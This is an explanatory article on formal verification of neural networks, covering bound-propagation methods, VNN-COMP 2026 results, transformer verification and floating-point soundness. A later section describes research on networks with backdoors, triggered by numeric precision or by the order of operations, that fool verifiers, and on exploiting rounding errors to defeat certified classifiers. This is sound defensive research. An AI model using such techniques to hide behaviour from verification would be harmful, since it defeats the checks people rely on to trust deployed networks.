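Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned this kind of encoding into a test for verifiers. The test is part of VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, whose latest results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Manino's 100 networks encode formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case, and a particular query about a malware classifier may also be easy. But if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network.

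A counterexample is a single input that anybody can run through the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of on–off patterns and may have no short form.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad 0 \leq x_1, x_2 \leq 1$$

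The task is to prove that $y \geq 0$.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each quantity in turn. Here $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on $y$ is then $0 - 1 = -1$. This bound is sound but too low to prove the property. No input reaches it, because the first ReLU is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when $x_1 = 1$. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they share their inputs.

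Linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in terms of the inputs. The first ReLU is always on, because $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The second can be on or off (researchers call it unstable). If the input $z$ of an unstable ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

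The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ it becomes $(z + 1)/2$. Because the second ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, its upper line gives a lower bound on $y$:

$$y \;\geq\; x_1 + x_2 - \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\geq\; -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The bound has improved from −1 to −0.5. The remaining error occurs at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where the true ReLU is 0 but the line above it is at 0.5.

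CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, carries such lines backwards through a network's layers until they bound the output in terms of the input. The lower line's slope $\alpha$ can be chosen freely, and the choice doesn't matter in this example but often does in larger networks. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting these slopes for all the unstable ReLUs to tighten the final bound. Other tools enclose the possible values in geometric shapes, such as zonotopes (boxes that a linear map has stretched and skewed), and push the shapes through the network layer by layer.

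All these methods are incomplete, so a bound of −0.5 may mean either that the property is false or that the bound is too loose.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the looseness by dividing a query into smaller ones. In the example, the verifier splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If it is positive or zero, the second ReLU is on and

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 \geq 0$$

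If the input to the second ReLU is negative, that ReLU is off and $y = x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$. Both cases satisfy the property, so the verifier has proved $y \geq 0$. This lower bound is the tightest possible because $y = 0$ whenever $x_2 = 0$.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Splitting $x_1$ at 0.5 raises the relaxed bound only from −1/2 to −1/3. More splits bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0 but never to 0, because some ReLU is always unstable on the small box around $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. Splitting inputs therefore works best when there are few of them and the property holds with some margin.

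Splitting on ReLUs is complete, because after enough splits every ReLU is fixed and the network is linear in each case, but each split can double the number of cases. Good verifiers choose the splits that tighten the bound most, discard a case as soon as its bound proves the property, and process many cases in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs).

Solver-based methods hand the case analysis to general-purpose software. In a mixed-integer program, each unstable ReLU gets a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and its output $h$ has to satisfy

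$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq z, \quad h \leq u\,a, \quad h \leq z - l\,(1 - a)$$

With $a = 0$, these constraints force $h$ to be zero, and with $a = 1$ they force it to equal $z$. The solver minimises $y$ over all inputs and switch settings, which gives 0 in the example. If $a$ can take fractional values, the upper limit on $h$ becomes the same line as in linear relaxation. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, instead uses a method from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, it adds a rule that stops it from exploring that combination again.

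Tools now often combine these methods. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and uses mixed-integer programs on small networks. Many tools also begin with an attack, because finding a counterexample ends the search at once. Projected gradient descent is a common choice. It repeatedly changes the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and moves the input back into $D$ if it falls outside.

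### What the 2026 competition tools solved

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related queries) received 100. Thirteen tools entered that year, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The competition had grown since 2025, when it had eight submissions and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

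α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the main queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

The 94% measures success on the competition's benchmarks, not on the questions an engineer might ask about her own network. Competitors propose many of the benchmarks, vote on which ones count, and tune their tools for them. Some of this selection makes the task harder. For the benchmark on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the α,β-CROWN team left out the images that plain CROWN could already verify.

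The results for individual benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
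| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu is the field's standard test. Its 45 networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. It recommends the advisory with the lowest score. One of the test's ten properties requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value. Such properties cover a region of possible encounters,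 which makes them more useful than robustness around a single example.

The first verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186 queries, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The small number of inputs partly explains the progress, because a verifier can divide the ranges of five inputs into many small boxes. The verifiers found counterexamples for 47 of the queries, about a quarter. Learning that a network violates its specification may be as useful to its owner as a proof.

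MalBeWare is the benchmark closest to the mail gateway. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 queries about its three malware classifiers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, settled 149. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones, and MalBeWare looks like one of them.

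That is good news for a vendor with a classifier of similar size. But Ladner and colleagues don't describe the MalBeWare properties, so the 121 proofs don't establish that those classifiers would still catch a malicious file after a malware author edits it. Whether they would depends on which changes to a file the perturbation sets include.

### Why a network with 138 million parameters made the list

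VGGNet16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters and is by far the largest network in the competition. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 queries about it, but this does not show that verifiers can now handle networks of this size.

The 18 queries concern small neighbourhoods of individual images. Some vary a single pixel, and others vary all 150,528 input values. A proof covers only one neighbourhood, so it gives no information about a different photograph of the same object. A property like those of ACAS Xu would have to cover every photograph in some category, and that set is as hard to describe formally as the set of all malware.

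The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. A verifier has to split only on ReLUs that can change state somewhere in $D$. If a query lets only one pixel change slightly, most of the ReLUs in a huge network may stay on or stay off over all of $D$, and the network is then close to linear there. The synthetic networks in TLL Verify Bench are another example. They have as many as 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs. Five tools settled every query.

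Networks much smaller than VGGNet16 can be harder to verify. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which have fewer than 2 million parameters. Their designers restricted most weights and intermediate values to +1 or −1, so a small change in the input can make an intermediate value jump. α,β-CROWN still found 36 counterexamples for these classifiers. It left 77 queries unsettled on vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16.

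### Training networks that verifiers can handle

The methods so far verify a network after it has been trained. Certified training instead accounts for verification during training. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on an example. A certified training step computes interval bounds for the whole perturbation set around the example and adjusts the weights to reduce the largest error those bounds allow. The network learns to keep its intervals narrow, which makes it more robust and easier to verify.

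Narrow intervals restrict what the network can compute, so this costs accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP softens the restriction by mixing two errors, one on an example altered by an attack and one from the interval bounds:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{interval}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more provable robustness and usually less accuracy. Only the party that trains a network can set $\lambda$, so the mail gateway's vendor could do so, but not a customer who receives finished weights.

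Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe over the whole perturbation set. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value it could reach if every query were settled.

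| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
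| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each colour value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would hardly notice. The standard CNN-7 network for this setting classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, but only 35.49% of images have a proof that no allowed change causes a misclassification. Nearly all of the gap comes from images for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. Only 134 queries timed out, so a better verifier would barely raise the proved percentage.

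At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, however, the wide network is more accurate than the narrow one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It also has more than twice as many timeouts, which leave robustness undecided, so it could still be the more robust of the two. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Ladner and colleagues regard verification as a growing bottleneck because progress in training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

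Kaulen then made a competition benchmark from 60 of these queries, choosing more of the slow and unsettled ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

### Why attention loosens bounds

The mail agent depends on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention to pass information between its tokens, which in an image classifier are patches of the image. For each token $i$, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are all lists of numbers. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

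$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. The middle step, called softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The first difficulty is that attention multiplies queries by keys, and both change with the input. An ordinary layer multiplies its uncertain inputs by fixed weights, and linear bounds pass through that multiplication without loss. Suppose two numbers $q$ and $k$ each lie between −1 and 1. Their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and no single plane fits closely above all of it. One sound upper bound is $1 + q - k$, but at $q = 1$ and $k = -1$ it gives 3, while the true product is −1. Another, $1 - q + k$, is exact at that point but gives 3 at $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, where the product is also −1.

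An earlier method always used the same one of these two planes. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine them. The smaller of two bounds $A$ and $B$ equals $A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$, so they can express the tighter bound with a ReLU and apply existing linear relaxations for ReLUs. They tested this on ten classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT model. In 1,400 queries, they asked how far the numbers representing selected words could move without changing the verdict. For most queries, their method proved larger safe distances than the earlier one, but it took longer.

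Softmax loosens the bounds further, because every weight depends on every score. If two tokens have scores that can each lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both values are 1, their weighted average is 1, because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds the two weights separately gets a lower bound of only 0.54 for that average.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly. The setting is a verifier that has a lower limit $\ell_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ for each of $K$ scores and wants the smallest possible weighted average of fixed numbers $c_j$. Changing one score while holding the others fixed moves the average in one direction only, so the minimum must occur with every score at one of its limits. That leaves $2^K$ combinations. But the average is smallest when the small $c_j$ get as much weight as possible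 and the large ones as little as possible. After sorting the $c_j$ from smallest to largest, the verifier therefore needs to try only $K + 1$ cut-off points:

$$\min_{0 \leq m \leq K} \; \frac{\sum_{j \leq m} c_j e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} c_j e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{j \leq m} e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} e^{\ell_j}}$$

For 16 tokens, this reduces 65,536 combinations to 17. In the example with two tokens it returns exactly 1.

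The improvement is large on easy tasks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained small transformers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the new method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified test images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. When the same kind of model had to distinguish all ten digits, the new method certified 1.2% and CROWN 0.1%. They also tested complete transformer blocks, which follow attention with an ordinary two-layer network, on pictures of clothing. The main model had one block and represented each token by 32 numbers. It classified 70.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and the new method raised its certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ from 5.6% to 14.0%.

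Those experiments also show how quickly the bounds loosen as $\varepsilon$ grows. A proof requires a positive lower bound on the margin between the right class and its rivals. For the clothing model, CROWN's average bound was 1.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, −7.8 at 0.02 and −38.2 at 0.03. The new method still reached only −4.6 at 0.03.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their bound is the best possible using separate limits on the scores, so a better treatment of softmax cannot close the rest of that gap. Further progress has to use information that those limits discard, such as which scores rise and fall together.

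The competition's vision transformers are in the same size range, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. At $\varepsilon = 1/255$, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but that result needs confirmation because the benchmark contains almost no queries with known counterexamples and so would not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs.

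### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. A weighted automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol. Each transition between states has a weight, and the automaton assigns the string a number by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and checking these machines, so if an automaton behaves almost like a language model, one could verify the automaton instead.

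The conversion first rewrites attention as a running calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps a weighted average of the values so far. It then builds a large table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. If a few patterns account for most of the table, a standard matrix technique extracts an automaton with as many states as there are patterns.

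The theory covers a transformer with a single attention layer, and both steps have problems at realistic sizes. The running calculation needs the last token's query from the start, so it describes how to compute one output but does not yet give one machine that works for all strings. The table grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings it covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a language model, beginnings of two tokens already require 2.5 billion rows.

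Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that samples a model's output to judge whether the model is close to a given automaton. The test can only show closeness within some tolerance and at some confidence level, so any conclusion about the model is statistical, even if the proof about the automaton is exact.

### The distance to a deployed language model

Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters. One with 7 billion is about 90,000 times larger than the competition's vision transformers. As VGGNet16 illustrates, size alone wouldn't rule out verification, but three other differences make it harder.

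Depth is one of them. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi worked with one transformer block and say that deep stacks of blocks are untested. Deployed models have dozens of blocks, and each block's bounds are computed from the already widened bounds of the block before. Research on larger models has begun. For example, the title of a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers presents ZonoGPT as a step "towards" enclosing the values inside large GPT models.

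Text inputs also differ from images. A small change in an image's pixel values is a small change in the picture, but for text the natural set $D$ would be all the messages that somebody might write. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model has to try nearly every string in $D$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. A verifier with access to the weights can avoid trying strings one by one, but only if it has a compact description of $D$ that its bounds can use.

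The safeNLP benchmark shows what researchers currently prove about networks that process language. An existing language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden units decides whether the sentence is of a given type, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with typos, changed words and new phrasing, and took the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. In each query, the verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 queries, 418 of them with proofs. These proofs cover the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs.

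Finally, the mail agent's model produces one token at a time, adding each to its input and running again, perhaps hundreds of times for one reply. A useful property would be that no email from a stranger can make the model request the payroll file. $D$ would then contain every such email together with every other text in the prompt, and $P$ would apply to the whole sequence of outputs. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves generating text.

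Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that research on models of this size has moved to other kinds of guarantees. Some hold only on average over a distribution of prompts, and others apply to the programs that filter a model's input or check an agent's actions while the agent runs.

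## Whether a proof holds for the running program

A verifier treats a network as a function on real numbers. The mail gateway runs a program that approximates this function with limited-precision numbers, so a correct proof about the function may not hold for the program. The proof itself may also be wrong, because verifiers are complicated programs with bugs.

### One sum with two answers

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format holds about 16 decimal digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion), but just above that only every second one. Since $2^{53} + 1$ falls in a gap, the computer rounds it to $2^{53}$, and the result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

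$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, and its results also depend on precision. The 32-bit format, which is standard in machine-learning libraries, cannot represent every integer above $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64.

A single unit of the malware classifier may add up thousands of products, and the file that stores the network doesn't fix the order in which they are added. That order depends on how the processor divides the work among parallel units, which algorithm a library picks for the workload, and whether the software has merged layers to save time. It can change between two runs on the same machine. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call the resulting mismatch the "implementation gap" and observe that most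 papers on verification assume that a proof carries over to the original network. They also found that the documentation for ONNX, the file format that current verifiers read, described convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

In an ordinary network, these differences usually affect only the last few digits of a score. They change a decision if the score lies extremely close to the threshold, or if somebody has built the network to magnify them.

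### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if the properties it proves are true of the real-number function $f$. It is practically sound if they are true of every output that the deployed program can produce. Let $E$ be the deployment environment, meaning the hardware, the software, the precision and the possible orders of operations, and let $r(x, E)$ be the set of outputs that the program can produce for input $x$. If the property is that the output is never negative, the two claims are

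$$\forall x \in D:\; f(x) \geq 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x \in D_E,\; \forall z \in r(x, E):\; z \geq 0$$

where $D_E$ contains the inputs in $D$ that the computer can represent.

The sum above shows how the left-hand claim can hold while the right-hand one fails. A verifier that computes $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ from left to right makes no rounding error and correctly proves that the result is at least 1. A program that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because its proof was already correct for the real numbers.

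Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier performs operations in the same order and with the same rounding as the program. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds are no longer guaranteed to be sound when the program may use any order, because for some sums the program's result falls outside the bounds computed in another order. A verifier can't try every order, as a sum of 20 terms has more than $10^{18}$. There is also no obvious worst order to check. For instance, adding the terms from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

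### Proofs that failed on real programs

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already produced such failures in honestly trained networks. They trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched its allowed perturbations for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated this with several ways of computing convolutions in the machine-learning library PyTorch and reported images that MIPVerify had wrongly ruled out.

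The attacker in this experiment does not change the network, but he needs an image for which the verifier's proof barely succeeds. Jia and Rinard looked for cases where changing the brightness factor by less than one ten-millionth made the proof fail. A vendor could avoid most such cases by requiring the malware score to exceed the threshold by some margin. However, a guessed margin gives no guarantee, because the possible rounding error depends on the weights. Jia and Rinard therefore reject ad hoc patches and insist that verifiers model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively. They also showed that someone who chooses the weights and architecture can make CROWN give wrong results, which matters to a customer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outsider's network.

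In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that some complete verifiers missed because of numerical errors in their optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it fooled MIPVerify and two other tools, but not the verifiers that relied on sound bound propagation alone.

The networks that Szász and colleagues designed themselves can also fool verifiers that bound the real-number function correctly. They started from a classifier of handwritten digits and gave it hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of the calculation. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. An attacker doesn't need to send a special input, because the environment is the trigger. (Backdoors hidden by cryptographic means work differently.)

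They then ran eight verifiers on 100 images. A verifier passed only if it refused to certify any of them.

| What the hidden behaviour depends on | Where it appeared | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At either 32 or 64 bits, as designed | All eight |
| Order of operations, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order of operations, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
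| Order of operations, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | All eight |

The eight environments combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest version misbehaved when it received images one at a time and worked normally on batches of ten. A mail gateway with such a classifier might let malware through at night, when attachments arrive one at a time, and block it during the day, even though the weights and their checksum had not changed.

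Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier must cover every order of operations, because nobody can list all the orders a complex deployment may use. This is their reply to the objection that certifying the hardest version was no practical mistake, since it never misbehaved in any environment tested. The precision result is harder to dismiss, because verifiers running in 64 bits certified a network that fails in 32 bits, the format its owner would probably use. DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono detected the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since those tools aren't guaranteed to cover other orders.

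### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also make mistakes on networks that nobody designed to deceive them. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. The counts in the report by Ladner and colleagues are very uneven:

| Tool | Results counted against it | Where they occurred |
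|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Manino's 3-SAT networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Manino's 3-SAT networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. It is an early prototype by David Shriver, and a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, made it output invalid counterexamples. These are fairly harmless errors, because anyone can detect them by running the counterexample through the network.

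A false proof is more dangerous than a missing or invalid counterexample, but the published counts don't separate them. The counts also include answers that weren't meant as proofs. For example, SobolBox samples a network's inputs and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it finds doesn't allow a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

The counts may also be too low. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they compare the tools' results. If one tool reports a proof and another submits a valid counterexample, they mark the proof wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof gets the same score as a true one.

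### Planted counterexamples and stricter rules

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark SoundnessBench to expose such proofs. It has 60 queries about two small networks, and some contain planted counterexamples that standard attacks such as projected gradient descent have difficulty finding. A tool that reports a proof for a query with a planted counterexample is wrong, even if no attack finds it.

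Five tools each proved 14 of the properties. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. CORA's result is acceptable to a security engineer because it gave no answer where it could not find one. NeuralSAT had eight results counted against it. α,β-CROWN had only one in the main track, on the benchmark its own team had proposed.

SoundnessBench covers only networks with standard layers and ReLUs. ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, did not take part in it. Known answers had no special role in the scoring, though the organisers say they will explore using them in future competitions.

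The rules for counterexamples changed in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample could fall short of violating the specification by a small tolerance. The tolerance altered the question, because a property can be true while a slightly stricter version of it is false. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both would be right.

Under the new rules, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run the input on a CPU using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overturns any other tool's proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools' proofs still count.

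The reference run is a floating-point calculation, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation could change the verdict in borderline cases. The competition therefore settles disputes about a real-number function by running one particular program. This method is reproducible, but the program's output can still differ from the function's exact value.

### What Vibecheck's second place means

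Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with an AI programming agent, using mostly Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term that usually means accepting code from an AI model without reading it closely. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It had no incorrect results in the main track.

Several tools from established research groups did worse on both counts, so AI authorship alone is a poor reason to distrust a verifier. But the evidence for Vibecheck's counterexamples is stronger than the evidence for its proofs. The organisers could run the 1,161 counterexamples, whereas they accepted the 1,947 proofs because no other tool had refuted them.

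Agreement among tools is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vibecheck adjusts its bounds in the style of α-CROWN, and SuperSimple uses a library from the α,β-CROWN team. If two tools share a method or misread the same ONNX operation, they can share a mistake. The benchmarks are also public, so a developer (or a programming agent) can fix the errors they reveal and leave others, which an attacker would look for.

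A customer might once have relied on a verifier's long record of use, or on experts who had read its code. A capable verifier that is two months old has no such record, and perhaps no human has read all of its code. The alternative is to check each proof separately.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof-producing verifier outputs a certificate with its verdict, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, uses the certificate to confirm the verdict. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier.

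The branch-and-bound proof for the network with two ReLUs split the query on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, which left $y = 2x_2$ in one case and $y = x_1 + x_2$ in the other. In the first case, a violation would require $2x_2 < 0$, but doubling the constraint $x_2 \geq 0$ gives $2x_2 \geq 0$. In the second, adding the constraints $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_2 \geq 0$ rules out a violation. A certificate for this proof lists the cases and the number of times to use each constraint. The checker confirms that no case is missing and does the additions, and it needs no information about how the verifier found the proof.

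Marabou, a verifier from the Reluplex team, can produce such certificates. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so the check itself can have rounding errors. Other researchers wrote a checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove a program correct. This checker calculates exactly but runs more slowly. Certificates for hard queries can also be very large.

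According to Cordeiro and colleagues, α,β-CROWN produced no certificates as of early 2025. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking them, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them from every competitor as a longer-term goal. ACT has a less demanding safeguard, which runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the resulting values fall inside the bounds ACT computed. This can reveal bugs but can't rule them out, and ACT still had ten results counted against it.

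Even a perfect checker confirms only a theorem about the real-number function. An engineer has to change how the program calculates or restrict where it runs to make the theorem hold for the running program.

### Integer arithmetic and fixed environments

A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, usually 8 bits long, each representing a multiple of a fixed step. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks to eliminate floating-point problems. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a way to achieve practical soundness.

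But quantisation produces a different network, which may be less accurate, and a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. Mainstream verifiers model networks with real numbers, so quantised networks need other methods, such as bit-level solvers or integer programming. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers, for which every tool failed to find a proof, are an extreme case of quantisation.

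The other option is to keep floating-point arithmetic and hold the environment constant. The owner fixes the machine type, library versions, precision, batch size and order of operations, and the verifier follows the same steps with the same rounding. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need assumptions this strong, but they don't offer such a verifier. Software support was also incomplete in early 2025. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime did not.

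Fixing the environment makes a network slower, because it restricts parallel execution and automatic choice of algorithms, which are there for speed. It also ties the proof to one configuration, so an update to a numerical library may require a new proof even if the weights stay the same. The mail gateway's owner could probably accept this for a small classifier on a single processor. The mail agent's owner could not fix the environment at all, because the provider controls the machines that run the model and can change them without telling anyone.

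## Choosing what to prove

Suppose the mail gateway's vendor has used a sound verifier, a second program has checked the proof, and the classifier runs in integer arithmetic on a fixed machine. The customer still needs to know which property the vendor proved. It might be that the malware score always lies between 0 and 1, which is also true of many classifiers that let every virus through.

### Properties that fit in a formula

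An output range like this is the easiest kind of property to write down. Monotonicity is nearly as easy. For the malware classifier, it could mean that the score never falls when a file gains a trait:

$$x \leq x' \implies f(x) \leq f(x')$$

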